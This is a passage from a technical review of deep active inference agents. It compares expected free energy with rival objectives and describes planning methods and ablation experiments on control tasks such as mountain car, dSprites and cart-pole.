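| Mountain car | 1 at the goal, otherwise 0 | Reward-only agent; variance-seeking agent | Optimal performance in a single trial; the others failed on average |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 1 for a catch, otherwise 0 | The same two agents | No clear difference; all levelled off after about 20 episodes |
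| Half-cheetah, running and flipping | At every step, for speed or rotation | Soft actor-critic after 100 episodes | Substantially higher reward |
| Ant in a maze | None | Random actions | Covered more of the maze in 35 episodes |

Soft actor-critic is another method without a world model. The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables. The results are averages over five random seeds, or four for the maze.

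The mountain car task gives the clearest evidence of what the information gain contributes. The reward-only agent used the same model and the same search, so only the lack of information gain can explain why it stayed in the region that random actions reach. The variance-seeking agent went where its model's output was most variable, which includes places that are merely noisy. On the cup task, random movements catch the ball often enough that exploring deliberately gains little. The half-cheetah experiment again compares an agent that has a model with one that doesn't, and it has no reward-only version to isolate the effect of the information gain. In the maze, the agent was compared only with chance.

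### Is expected free energy a free energy?

The 2020 agent does not actually minimise expected free energy. Its objective came out of a dispute about where that quantity comes from.

*Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2018) gives the usual justification for scoring plans by expected free energy. An agent that infers its own behaviour needs a prior over plans. If everything it does minimises free energy, the only consistent prior is that it will choose plans with low free energy in the future. Future observations are unknown, so the agent has to use the free energy it expects.

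The argument assumes that expected free energy is what variational free energy becomes when one applies it to the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, deny this. Variational free energy compares the model with the belief the agent holds after an observation. Carrying that over to a future step and averaging over predicted observations gives what they call the free energy of the future:

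FEF(π) = E[ln q(s|o, π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

Expected free energy has the belief held before the observation in its place:

G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

The expected free energy, G, equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain, E[ln q(s|o, π) − ln q(s|π)]. On this account, the information gain term, which makes the agent explore, comes from how G is defined rather than from minimising free energy.

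The two quantities also relate differently to surprise. With preferences over observations, they come to

FEF(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] + error of the belief

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] + error of the belief − information gain

Like variational free energy, FEF is an upper bound on surprise, but averaged over predicted observations. G falls below the expected surprise when the information gain exceeds the error, and lowering it further need not lower the surprise. Millidge and colleagues consider the reply that the information gain shrinks to zero as the agent learns, so G becomes an upper bound again in the long run. They accept this as a reason to explore, but point out that reinforcement learning researchers give the same reason for adding an exploration bonus by hand.

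They propose a different objective, the free energy of the expected future:

FEEF(π) = KL[q(o, s|π) ‖ p̃(o, s)]

The free energy of the expected future is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it would like to happen. It splits into an information gain and a term that compares the observations predicted for each state with the preferred ones. Once an observation has arrived, this objective reduces to ordinary variational free energy, so an agent could use it for both perception and planning. Expected free energy doesn't reduce this way. Millidge later used the free energy of the expected future for a model-based agent because its mathematical origin is clearer.

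Parr and Friston had already looked for a single objective by another route. Their generalised free energy treats future observations as hidden states about which the agent has beliefs:

GFE(π) = E[ln q(o|π) + ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

where p̃(o, s) is now proportional to p(o|s) p(s) p̃(o). The agent no longer needs a special prior over plans, because low expected free energy follows from the objective. A side effect is optimism. The preferences are part of the model that the agent uses for inference, so they pull its beliefs about future states towards the outcomes it wants. The formula also treats observations and states as separate in its entropy terms while averaging over them jointly, and Parr and Friston say that this mismatch is the source of the information-seeking term. An objector could say that they have moved the extra ingredient without explaining it.

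We can compare the four objectives using the cheese box example. The agent chooses between sniffing at the box and sniffing across the room. Its beliefs are exact, its preferences concern only the smell, and all scores are in nats.

| Objective | At the box | Across the room |
|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | 0.572 | 0.847 |
| Generalised free energy | 0.572 | 0.847 |
| Free energy of the future | 0.847 | 0.847 |
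| Free energy of the expected future | 0.159 | 0.159 |

Expected and generalised free energy both favour the box here. The free energy of the future neither favours nor penalises it, because with preferences over observations this objective places no value on information. Millidge and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that it actively discourages exploration. That is true if the preferences are in the likelihood instead, with the ordinary prediction as the prior over states. Sniffing at the box then scores 1.122, and the agent stays away from it.

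The last row shows a problem with the critics' own proposal, the free energy of the expected future. They write that it produces the same information-seeking behaviour as expected free energy because it contains the same information gain. It also rewards states whose observations are unpredictable, which they describe as a further exploratory drive. But for this agent the two effects cancel exactly, leaving only the risk. In general, the free energy of the expected future is the expected free energy without its ambiguity term. The cancellation doesn't occur in the 2020 agent because its preferences cover only the reward, while its information gain comes from predictions of the next state.

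### Later replies

Some supporters still introduce expected free energy by definition and defend it by what it achieves. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* introduces planning through a prior over paths that favours low expected free energy. It defends this by arguing that the resulting behaviour is optimal under both Bayesian decision theory and experimental design, the statistics of choosing informative experiments. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview from outside the field, also introduces expected free energy by definition.

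The most direct reply is *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, which first appeared in 2025. Its epistemic priors, described above, make ordinary variational free energy equal to

F = E[G(π)] + complexity

up to a constant. A third prior favours observations that would teach the agent about the model's parameters. The agent's choice depends on the complexity as well as on G, so the result does not single out G as the quantity to minimise. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the construction to agents that are also learning how their actions change the world. Its approach is to "keep the objective and change the model". It still has to add the action-entropy term described earlier to the objective.

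These replies show that a free energy can contain the information-seeking term, but not that a system which minimises free energy must have the priors in question. The critics had doubted only that the ordinary model's free energy could contain the term.

The 2025 work also tested the priors, using tables instead of neural networks. In a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue elsewhere that reveals which arm, the agent with epistemic priors visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. Two versions without these priors never visited the cue and succeeded about half the time. In a larger grid world, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, it succeeded 89% of the time with the priors, and just as often without them if the objective included a correction for over-optimistic planning. The agent comes across the key and the door while moving around,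 so it doesn't need to look for information first.

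## How does the agent choose actions without scoring every plan?

Even when estimating one plan's score takes little computation, scoring millions of plans takes too much. The agent can instead learn to predict the scores in advance, search only the promising branches of a tree of possible futures, or start with a rough plan and keep improving it. Learning to predict the scores moves most of the computation into training, while the other two methods still do much of it when the agent chooses an action.

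### Learning the scores in advance

*Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients* (Millidge, 2019) replaces planning with two networks. A value network takes a state and predicts the expected free energy of each action, including everything that follows from it. A policy network takes the same state and outputs a probability for each action. To act, the agent only has to run the policy network once, however far ahead the consequences lie.

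The value network can learn without simulating whole plans because expected free energy is a sum over time steps. The score of an action is therefore the score of its immediate result plus the score of the rest:

G(s, a) = −r − information gain + E[G(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state and a′ the action the policy network picks there. The preference prior is the exponential of the reward, so −r replaces −ln p̃(o). The last term is unknown, so the agent estimates it with the value network's own current prediction, a method called bootstrapping.

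Suppose a goal is three steps away, and the last step scores −1 while the other two score 0. The network starts by predicting 0 for every step. The first round of training lowers its prediction for the last step to −1. In the second round, that prediction enters the target for the middle step, so the prediction for the middle step also falls to −1. The third round does the same for the first step, so the network's prediction there reflects the goal only after three rounds.

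Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent draws an action from the policy network, carries it out, and stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory buffer.
2. The program draws a random batch from the buffer. Consecutive experiences are very similar, and training on them in order would fit the networks too closely to recent events.
3. The transition model learns to predict each next state from the state and action.
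4. The value network learns to match −r − information gain + G(s′, a′). A frozen copy of the network supplies the last term, and the program renews the copy every fifty epochs. Otherwise each update would also move the target.
5. The policy network learns to reduce KL[q(a|s) ‖ p(a|s)], where p(a|s) is a softmax over −γG(s, a) and γ is the precision.

The loss in step 5 is part of the variational free energy because the agent treats its own action as a hidden variable and assumes in advance that it will favour actions with low expected free energy. The precision sets how strongly it favours them. Millidge used a precision of 1 throughout. If two actions have expected free energies of 1 and 2 nats, this precision gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, while a precision of 5 would raise the first to 99%.

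The full algorithm also has an encoder and a decoder. But the agent could observe the complete state in every task, so Millidge left both out of the experiments. The three remaining networks had 100 hidden units each. The results therefore concern only action selection and give no evidence about learning from images.

Millidge compared the agent with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from rewards, and with an actor-critic method, which trains a policy network using a value network. All three used networks of similar size and the same training settings.

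| Task | Numbers in the state | Actions | Reward | Result for the active inference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 2 | 1 per step until the pole falls | Reached the maximum average of 500; the others did not |
| Acrobot: swing up a two-jointed pendulum | 6 | 3 | −1 per step until the arm is above the horizontal | Better than both |
| Lunar Lander: land on a pad | 8 | 4 | 100 for landing, with a small cost for firing the engines | Similar to both, but worse than a plain policy gradient |

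The CartPole averages, taken over 20 runs of 15,000 episodes, are a little misleading because they mainly reflect how many runs succeeded. Most runs of every method reached 500, but some failed almost completely. In the failed runs, the policy had suddenly put all its probability on one action, which tips the pole over at once, a failure Millidge calls policy collapse.

The active inference agent did better because its loss favors entropy in the choice of action, which makes a collapse less likely to be permanent. Its reward still swung between the maximum and almost nothing within a run. Without the entropy term, its average reward fell to about the level of the actor-critic agent.

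Removing the information gain term made little or no difference on any task. Millidge suggests that random exploration was enough for problems this simple. The program measured information gain as the transition model's error in predicting the observed state. This error shrank to nearly zero long before the policy and value networks settled, so the agent had almost no bonus to seek. Prediction error is also not information gain in the strict sense, so the experiment is a weak test of that term.

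Millidge blames errors in the value network for the agent's results on Lunar Lander. A plain policy gradient avoids these errors by using the total reward actually received in each episode.

### How close is this to a policy gradient?

A policy gradient method adjusts the policy network directly to increase expected reward. Its similarity to Millidge's method becomes clear if one writes out the divergence from step 5. The logarithm of the softmax is −γG(s, a) minus a normalising constant, so

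KL[q(a|s) ‖ p(a|s)] = γ Σₐ q(a|s) G(s, a) − H[q(a|s)] + constant

The agent therefore lowers the average expected free energy of its actions while keeping their entropy high. The gradients that the two methods follow downhill are

- Active inference: γ Σₐ ∇q(a|s) G(s, a) − ∇H[q(a|s)]
- Policy gradient: −E[∇ln q(a|s) R]

where R is the reward that follows the action. The second is the score-function estimator from the training of variational autoencoders, applied to actions.

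Millidge lists several differences between active inference and policy gradients, and leaves open how much some of them matter. Active inference works with the probabilities of actions, while policy gradients work with their logarithms. This makes no difference on average, because ∇q equals q∇ln q. Active inference also puts the scores through a softmax first. This only adds a normalising constant, which is the same for every action and so cannot change which policy is best.

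Active inference differs from a policy gradient in its entropy term, which was decisive on CartPole. It also adds up the scores of all the actions, whereas a policy gradient uses only the action the agent took. This reduces noise, but it relies on the value network's estimates for actions the agent may never have tried in that state. A basic policy gradient can learn only from data the current policy produced, while Millidge's agent can reuse everything in its buffer.

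Reinforcement learning researchers had already introduced each of these improvements separately. Millidge sees a sign of "deeper significance" in active inference yielding them all at once. That may be so, but the entropy term also follows from control as inference. The information gain term does not, but it had little effect on these tasks, so the agent was in practice an actor-critic method with an entropy bonus.

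### Searching a tree of futures

A year later, Fountas, Sajid and colleagues, in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, objected that bootstrapped scores depart from the explicit planning of classical active inference. Their agent plans from images. It has an encoder, a decoder, a transition model and a policy network, which they call the habitual network. Its score includes information gain about both states and parameters, and the agent uses dropout to represent uncertainty about the parameters.

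The agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The tree's root is the present, each branch is an action, and each node is the latent state that the action leads to. Planning goes like this:

1. The encoder takes in the current image, and the mean of its belief becomes the root.
2. The program moves down the tree. At each state it has already explored, it calculates U(s, a) = −G(s, a) + k q(a|s) / (1 + N(s, a)) for every action. Here G is the best estimate so far of the expected free energy, q the habit network's probability, N the number of earlier visits and k a constant. It then samples an action from a softmax over U.
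3. When it reaches a new state, it samples an action from the habit network instead, and the transition model predicts what comes next.
4. It scores the new part of the path and passes the result back up to update the estimates for every state along the way.
5. It repeats this until one action at the root has a clear lead in visits or the budget of loops runs out. The agent then samples its action in proportion to the visits.

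The second term of U has the most influence early in the search and shrinks as an action is visited more often. Suppose two actions have estimated scores of 1.0 and 1.2 nats, where lower is better, the habit network gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and k is 1. After one visit to each, U is −0.9 for the first and −0.8 for the second, so the search favours the second action, which has the higher habit probability. After three visits to each, the values are −0.95 and −1.0, and the search favours the first action, which has the better score.

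The habit network learns by imitating the planner. Given the previous state, it trains to reproduce the action the agent just took. This makes later searches more efficient, and in familiar situations the habit network can choose actions without any search.

The tree search accounts for less uncertainty than the theory suggests. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) describes each expansion as using only the mean of the transition model's prediction. For the robot with slipping wheels, which moves either 1.4 or 0.6 metres, the mean is 1.0 metres, so the search would continue from a place where the robot never ends up.

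### Letting the planner adjust the model

Fountas and colleagues also connected planning to the learning of the transition model. They divide the variance of its predictions by a precision ω, which depends on how much the habit network q(a) disagreed with the planner p(a) at the previous step:

ω = α / (1 + e^(−(b − D)/c)) + d, with D = KL[q(a) ‖ p(a)]

where α, b, c and d are fixed numbers. Early in training the two disagree, so the precision is low and the transition model's predictions are broad. As the habit network catches up, the precision rises. Doubling ω doubles the penalty on an encoder whose mean differs from the prediction by a given amount, so the encoder has to keep its beliefs closer to what the transition model expects.

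The researchers compare varying the precision to attention, because the precision determines which transitions the agent learns in detail. The effect resembles raising the weight β on the divergence term of a variational autoencoder. Agents with varying precision learned latent states with more independent components than agents whose precision was fixed at its average value. Such states should be easier to predict, because the transition model treats the components as independent.

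### Sorting shapes and finding food

The first test used dSprites, a set of simple images, each showing a square, an ellipse or a heart. The agent can move the shape up, down, left or right and must move it across the bottom edge. The reward ranges from −1 to 1 and depends on the shape and where it crosses.

Agents with and without the information terms collected similar rewards, but agents with the terms visited more positions and learned to predict the reward more accurately. The agents looked only one step ahead in this comparison, so it tests the score rather than the tree search.

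The search stops early when one action's lead is large enough, and the agent did best when the required lead was about 0.8. The program measures the lead as the action's share of visits minus the share it would have if all actions were visited equally. With four actions, the lead can't exceed 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so if the program applied the rule as published, the agent did best when the search never stopped early.

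The second test was Animal-AI, a three-dimensional world in which the agent has three actions and should approach green objects and avoid red ones. Here the best settings were 16 loops and a required lead of 0.1, so an action needed about 43% of the visits. When the researchers switched off its visual input, the agent could continue the task for a while, but its performance fell as the blackout went on. The transition model has no memory beyond the current latent state, so the agent had to rely on a chain of one-step predictions.

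After two million training iterations, the agent did considerably better than two reinforcement learning methods, DQN and A2C. It did about as well as a third, PPO2, and its results varied less between runs. None of the three has a world model, and all ran with default settings.

The training data make the comparison hard to interpret. To save computation, Fountas and colleagues trained their agent on data from a simple rule of moving towards the greenest pixels. Green objects carry the reward, so this rule already solves much of the task. The researchers present the comparison as an illustration, not a thorough benchmark, and say it is unclear whether using the full expected free energy works better than simply seeking reward.

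### Growing the model instead

Branching-time active inference also searches a tree, but the tree is part of the generative model. Each node has a full belief about the state instead of a single value. The program computes these beliefs by message passing, which sends summaries of beliefs between neighbouring variables until the free energy stops falling. The model's probabilities come from tables, so the model needs no training if the designer supplies the tables.

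To choose which node to expand, Champion and colleagues use an older rule than Fountas and colleagues, one that needs no habit network:

−ḡ + k √(ln n / m)

where ḡ is the node's average cost so far, m the number of times the search has selected it and n the number of visits to its parent. The square root is large for neglected nodes. The program then adds every possible next action to the selected node, calculates the expected free energy of each, and passes the lowest cost back towards the root.

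Passing costs back in this way relates the method to sophisticated inference, in which the agent considers how it will make later choices. A second version passes costs forward, from the root to the leaves, and corresponds to standard active inference.

With K expansions, the branching version stores a number of beliefs proportional to K, rather than a set of beliefs for every plan. This helps only if a few expansions are enough, so Champion and colleagues built a task where a few should be enough. Each step offers seven actions. Five lead straight to a bad state. The other two look fine, but one leads into a trap that becomes apparent only at the eighth step.

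An agent that lists every plan must consider 7^8 = 5,764,801 of them, and the standard agent ran out of memory on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. With 20 expansions per decision, the branching agent avoided the trap in all 100 runs, which took 0.84 seconds each. With 10 or 15, it fell into the trap about half the time. It has to follow two equally attractive paths until they differ, which takes about 15 expansions even without detours.

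On a smaller version with 16,807 plans, the standard agent took 1,177 seconds and the branching agent took 0.19. The two programs were written in different languages, but that can hardly explain a 6,000-fold difference. However, the task favours tree search, because the agent can recognise most bad actions immediately. Champion and colleagues argue that many hard problems are like this, including chess, where often only one of dozens of legal moves avoids losing.

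Preferences can also mislead a shallow search. In a maze, the agent observed its distance from the exit, ignoring walls, and preferred small distances. At the start, every move increased this distance. With 10 or 15 expansions, the agent never left its starting position in 100 runs, and with 20 it always escaped. When the researchers added preferences over the cells of the maze, 15 expansions were enough. A better preference prior can therefore replace some of the search, but writing one requires knowledge of the maze.

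The researchers also ran both kinds of tree search on dSprites. With average reward rescaled to 0–100%, their agent solved 96.9% of the task, and their re-run of Fountas and colleagues' agent solved 84.1%. Each took just over five seconds per episode, with the deep agent running on a graphics card.

But the agents faced different problems. The branching agent received the shape and its approximate position (216 possible states), along with a correct table of what each action does. The deep agent had to learn all this from images, which took about two days of training. We therefore can't judge from the gap which search is better, although it suggests that learning the model was a larger obstacle than searching it.

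### Searching over continuous actions

These trees need a short list of actions. A robot arm with seven joints has infinitely many possible actions, and even with only three settings per joint it would have 3^7 = 2,187 combinations at every step. Agents with continuous actions usually start from a whole plan and refine it.

The best-known way to do this is the cross-entropy method, which draws plans from a Gaussian, refits the Gaussian to the best of them and repeats. Tschantz and colleagues used it for their exploring agents.

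For example, suppose a plan has a single action, whose best value is 2. The search starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If it draws a large number of values and keeps the 10% closest to 2, those have a mean of 1.70 and a standard deviation of 0.35. A second round, starting from that mean and standard deviation, gives 2.00 and 0.04. The method needs no derivatives, so the score can be any function the program can calculate.

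Replanning after every action, as these agents do, is called model-predictive control. It limits the harm from a bad prediction late in the plan, but it requires a full search before every action. Tschantz and colleagues' 2020 agent predicts 147,000 steps in each search.

A Gaussian has only one peak, which is a problem if there are two good plans. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on the left, at −1, or on the right, at +1. The best plans will include some of each, so the new mean will be close to 0, which would steer the robot into the pillar. Further rounds usually settle on one side by chance, but this may not happen before the budget runs out.

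In a 2021 thesis, Millidge combined this search with a policy network. The search's first Gaussian normally contains no information about the task. In the hybrid agent, the policy network proposes an action, the transition model predicts the next state, and these two steps repeat until there is a complete plan for the search to refine. Fountas and colleagues' habit network guides their tree search in a similar way.

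Millidge tested the hybrid on a simple task, moving across a plane to a goal. Early in training, the policy network's proposals were very uncertain and hardly influenced the final plan. By the end, they were so good that the search barely changed them. In principle, a designer could therefore shorten the search as the agent gains experience.

If the actions are continuous and every part of the score is smooth, the agent can also improve a plan by gradient descent. It simulates the plan once, then uses backpropagation to calculate how the score would change with each action. It adjusts the actions and keeps the network weights fixed. The 2026 planner by Nuijten and de Vries, described earlier, works this way.

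For example, suppose the final position is the sum of two actions, and the score is half the squared distance from a goal at 2. If both actions start at 0, the derivative of the score with respect to each is −2. With a step size of 0.25, the first update raises both actions to 0.5, and the second raises them to 0.75. The agent can compute how to change every action from one simulation, whereas the cross-entropy method has to compare many random plans.

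But gradients carry only local information. If the reward is 0 everywhere except at the goal, its gradient is zero away from the goal, and only an information term can change the plan. The derivative for an early action is also a product of the derivatives of all the later transitions. Over 29 transitions, the effect of a change shrinks to about two billionths of its original size if each transition halves it, and grows about 128,000-fold if each multiplies it by 1.5.

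### What each method assumes

| Method | Actions | How far ahead it looks | What has to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value and policy networks, as in Millidge's 2019 agent | A short list | No fixed limit | The value network's predictions |
| Tree search | A short list | Furthest along the branches it favours | The transition model, along those branches |
| Cross-entropy method | Continuous | A fixed number of steps | The transition model, for any plan it may draw |
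| Gradient descent | Continuous | A fixed number of steps | The transition model and its derivatives |

Discounting puts a practical limit on a value network's otherwise unlimited horizon. In the version in Millidge's thesis, each step counts 1% less than the one before, so a reward 100 steps away has 37% of its full weight. Accounting for such a distant reward still takes a value network little computation, while a planner would have to chain 100 predictions, with errors building up along the way.

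Planners also tend to choose plans that the model overrates by mistake. If an agent compares 1,000 equally good plans and each score has an independent error of about 1 nat, the plan it chooses will look about 3.2 nats better than it is. Comparing more plans makes this worse, unless the score accounts for the model's uncertainty.

A planner, however, can adapt immediately if the designer changes the preference prior, because its next search uses the new one, whereas a value network has to learn its scores again. Information gain causes the same problem even if the preferences stay fixed, because it shrinks as the agent learns and the network's scores keep going out of date.

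Millidge describes the choice between policy networks and planners as another case of amortised versus iterative inference, this time about actions. Planners need much less experience than policy networks but more computation for each decision. For states, optimising each belief separately is usually more accurate than amortising, but in the reinforcement learning results available in 2021, Millidge found that policy networks generally ended up performing better than planners when given enough data. Millidge suggests that this is partly because a whole sequence of actions is harder to infer than a single one, and partly because a Gaussian is too crude to describe a good plan.

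## Does the information-seeking term improve learning?

The most direct test of the information gain term is to remove it and see whether the agent gets worse. According to Wei, earlier experiments show that the term makes agents cover more of the state space and often perform better. The ablations described so far gave more mixed results. The term was decisive on Tschantz and colleagues' mountain car, but made little or no difference to Millidge's agent. Two later studies removed it from agents that learn their whole world model from experience, with opposite results. One agent solved its task only without the term, while the other failed three of four tasks without it.

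### An agent built one network at a time

*Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023, later revised) reviews eight earlier approaches and concludes that nobody had published a complete deep active inference agent. For example, Fountas and colleagues' agent treats its network weights as uncertain when it scores plans, but as ordinary numbers without a prior when it trains. Champion and colleagues also struggled to reproduce that agent's results on Animal-AI. They therefore built their own agent in stages, which makes it easier to trace a failure to the network that causes it.

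The task was a version of dSprites, the shape-moving task from Fountas and colleagues' experiments. The agent must move squares to the bottom left corner, and ellipses and hearts to the bottom right. Each action moves the shape eight positions. When the shape crosses the bottom edge, the reward is zero in the middle, rises linearly towards the correct corner and falls towards the wrong one. If the shape has not crossed after 50 actions, the episode ends with a reward of −1. Every agent took 500,000 actions, with one training step after each.

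| Stage | Networks | How it acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Encoder, decoder | At random | Learned to reconstruct images; total reward about −7,000 |
| Hidden Markov model | Adds a transition model | At random | Learned to predict sequences of images; total reward about −7,000 |
| "Critical" hidden Markov model | Adds a value network | By the value network's scores | Solved the task only without an information term |
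| Full agent (preprint only) | Adds a policy network | By the policy network | 14 of 15 versions crashed; the other did no better than chance |

At the third stage, the value network learns a score for each action by bootstrapping, as in Millidge's agent. The preprint tests five scores, four with some kind of information term and one that is only the negative reward. It combines each score with three ways of choosing an action: taking the action with the best score, sampling from a softmax over the scores, or using the ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with a probability that shrinks during training and otherwise takes the best one.

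The reward-only agent solved the task with the best-action and ε-greedy rules, and learned faster with ε-greedy. No agent solved it with softmax sampling. Champion and colleagues suggest that the value network's scores were too close for the softmax to separate them. Their plots support this, because the entropy of the reward-only agent's action probabilities stayed above about 1.24 nats, close to the 1.386 nats of four equally likely actions. A higher softmax precision might have helped.

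In the preprint, a deep Q-network earned a total of about 50,000 and beat all the staged agents. In the revised version, the reward-only agent with the ε-greedy rule beat the Q-network and two other standard methods, A2C and PPO. We can't learn much about active inference from either result, because the reward-only value network does the same job as a deep Q-network, except that it takes latent states as input instead of images, and the agent doesn't use the transition model to choose actions.

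The preprint also illustrates why exploration matters. The hidden Markov model, which acted at random, learned to predict the effects of actions better than the reward-only agent, which solved the task but encountered a narrower range of situations.

### Why the agent kept choosing "down"

With the main information term, the agent chose "down" almost every time, and the entropy of its action probabilities quickly fell to zero. To find the cause, the preprint compares this agent's networks with those of the reward-only agent, layer by layer. Most layers had learned similar representations, but the layers that output variances differed. The reward-only agent's transition model gave confident predictions throughout. The other agent's model gave confident predictions for "down" but very uncertain ones for the other three actions, which suggests that the agent had gathered too little data on them.

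If an agent uses only one action, "down" is the best choice. The shape then crosses the bottom edge wherever it started, so the average reward is zero, while using only "up", "left" or "right" always ends in −1. But this doesn't explain why the agent settled on a single action.

The information term in its score was the divergence of the filtered state, which the encoder infers from the next image, from the imagined state, which the transition model predicts:

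G(s, a) = KL[imagined ‖ filtered] − ψr + (the score of what follows)

Here r is the reward and ψ sets the strength of the preference. Each time the agent chooses "down", the transition model trains on another example of "down" and predicts its outcome better, so the divergence shrinks. The agent minimises G, so a smaller divergence makes "down" more attractive, and the agent chooses it again. The predictions for the other actions stay poor because the agent doesn't practise them. Curiosity should instead make the most practised action the least interesting.

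The trouble begins with an approximation. In the exact expected free energy, the information term is

−E[ln p(s|o) − ln q(s|π)]

where the average runs over states and observations drawn together. Each observation comes from the state that accompanies it, so on average the belief after the observation gives that state a higher probability than the prediction did. The bracket is positive on average, and the minus sign turns it into a bonus. Champion and colleagues replace p(s|o) with the encoder's belief and then average over states drawn from the transition model alone. These states have no connection to the observation. The encoder's belief is usually narrower than the prediction, so it gives most of them a lower probability, and the bonus becomes a penalty.

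The cheese box shows what this does to the choice between sniffing at the box, which yields 0.275 nats of information, and sniffing across the room, which yields none. These are the five versions from the preprint, averaged over whether the agent smells cheese:

| Term added to the negative reward | At the box | Across the room |
|---|---|---|
| KL[imagined ‖ filtered], the main version | +0.352 | 0 |
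| KL[filtered ‖ imagined] | +0.275 | 0 |
| Entropy of imagined − entropy of filtered | +0.275 | 0 |
| Entropy of filtered − entropy of imagined | −0.275 | 0 |
| None (reward only) | 0 | 0 |

Lower values are better, so three of the four information terms make the agent avoid the box. With the preferences from the earlier example, the exact expected free energy makes it sniff at the box 57% of the time. The main version reduces this to 41%.

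Only the fourth version has the sign that the theory prescribes. With the ε-greedy rule, its free energy became "not a number" after about 270,000 steps, so we can't judge from that run whether seeking information helps. The fourth version also failed with the other two rules, so the sign may not be the whole explanation. The preprint's formulas also leave some doubt about what the program computed, because they have the agent choose the action with the highest expected free energy. The revised version corrects this to the lowest.

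Champion and colleagues found a related fault using probability tables. As they made the observations less informative, E[ln p(s|o) − ln q(s|π)] shrank, as it should. But when they kept the observations nearly uninformative and moved the prior used to compute p(s|o) away from the prediction q(s|π), it became strongly negative. Suppose an agent predicts that a box is full with probability 0.9 but computes its later belief from a prior of 0.1. If the observation reveals nothing, that belief stays at 0.1, and the formula gives −1.76 nats when the true information gain is zero.

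Bayes' rule would avoid this by starting from the agent's own prediction. But the staged agent's encoder receives only images, not the predicted state, so its belief is not guaranteed to be an update of the prediction. *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part I* (2023) proposes defining information seeking mathematically, as maximising mutual information or a bound on it, rather than by how the agent appears to behave. Mutual information is never negative, so neither the penalty nor the −1.76 meets this stricter standard.

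The size of the term made the problem worse. In another test, the agents maximised reward alone for 200,000 steps, and then the researchers added a percentage of the information term. Even 1% drastically reduced the reward. A divergence between narrow Gaussians can be very large. If both have a standard deviation of 0.05 in one latent dimension and their means differ by 0.25, that dimension alone contributes 12.5 nats, while a single reward lies between −1 and 1.

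In the revised version, the researchers also made the preference stronger instead. They report these scores, with a deeper value network in the last two columns because the original had trouble predicting large numbers:

| ψ | Reward only | With information term | Reward only, deeper | With information term, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
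| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Setting ψ to 1,000 is equivalent to keeping 0.1% of the information term. The agent thus does well when the term is too weak to matter, and the term does not clearly help at any setting.

### Keeping the uncertainty in the last layer

The agent of Nuijten and de Vries seeks information about the weights of its own model. As described earlier, it keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the last layer only, a design called a Bayesian last layer. The earlier layers turn the current latent state x and action u into a vector of 32 features, φ(x, u). The last layer is linear:

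x′ = x + Wᵀφ(x, u) + noise with variance Σ

Once training has fixed the features, finding W is a linear regression, and Bayes' rule gives the distribution over W exactly. Its spread depends on the matrix

S = (αI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹

Each row of Φ holds the features of one recorded transition. The prior over the weights has precision α, which the researchers set to 1. S is smaller in directions of feature space where there are more data.

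The variance of the predicted next state is (1 + φᵀSφ)Σ if the agent is unsure of W, and Σ if it knows W. The information gain is the difference between the two entropies. For each latent dimension,

½ ln[(1 + φᵀSφ)Σ] − ½ ln Σ = ½ ln(1 + φᵀSφ)

Suppose there are only two features. Slow movements have the features (1, 0) and fast ones have (0, 1), and the agent has recorded only slow movements.

| Slow movements recorded | φᵀSφ for a slow movement | Gain from a slow movement | Gain from a fast movement |
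|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.347 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.347 |

The gains are in nats per latent dimension, so the total for an agent with three latent dimensions would be three times as large. Practice makes an action less attractive here, whereas it made "down" more attractive to the staged agent. The calculation takes one pass through one network and one matrix product, so it needs less computation than an ensemble or dropout. The decoder also has a Bayesian last layer, which gives a similar gain for its weights.

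The agent has neither a value network nor a policy network. At every step it plans 40 steps ahead by gradient descent:

1. It starts from two plans, the previous one shifted by a step and a fresh one.
2. It simulates 16 trajectories for each, drawing one set of last-layer weights per trajectory, and adds up the negative log-preference minus the information gains.
3. It backpropagates through the simulation and adjusts the plan, ten times in all.
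4. It keeps the better plan, carries out the first action and starts again.

Ten updates do not finish the optimisation. More updates would lower the score by a further 0.1 to 4.3 nats, but an estimate from 16 trajectories varies by 1.4 to 7.6 nats, and the next step continues from the same plan anyway.

### Four tasks with sparse rewards

Nuijten and de Vries tested the agent on a pendulum, a mountain car, an acrobot and a pole on a cart. Each starts at rest at the bottom and has to swing to build up energy. The log-preference is about −6.9 everywhere except near the goal, where it rises to 0, so it gives the agent no direction until the agent gets close. All settings except episode length were the same across tasks. The agent had ten episodes, or 3,000 to 5,000 steps, for each of ten random seeds.

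The comparison methods, which received the same reward function, were PETS, soft actor-critic (SAC) and MBPO, which trains a policy on short simulated trajectories from a learned model. The researchers also gave PETS a bonus for disagreement within its ensemble, with the best of four weights for each task. The table shows the percentage of steps at the goal in the tenth episode, averaged over the seeds:

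| | Pendulum | Mountain car | Acrobot | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 75 | 38 | 21 | 89 |
| Without information terms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| PETS | 0 | 0 | 3 | 42 |
| PETS with tuned bonus | 27 | 33 | 13 | 42 |
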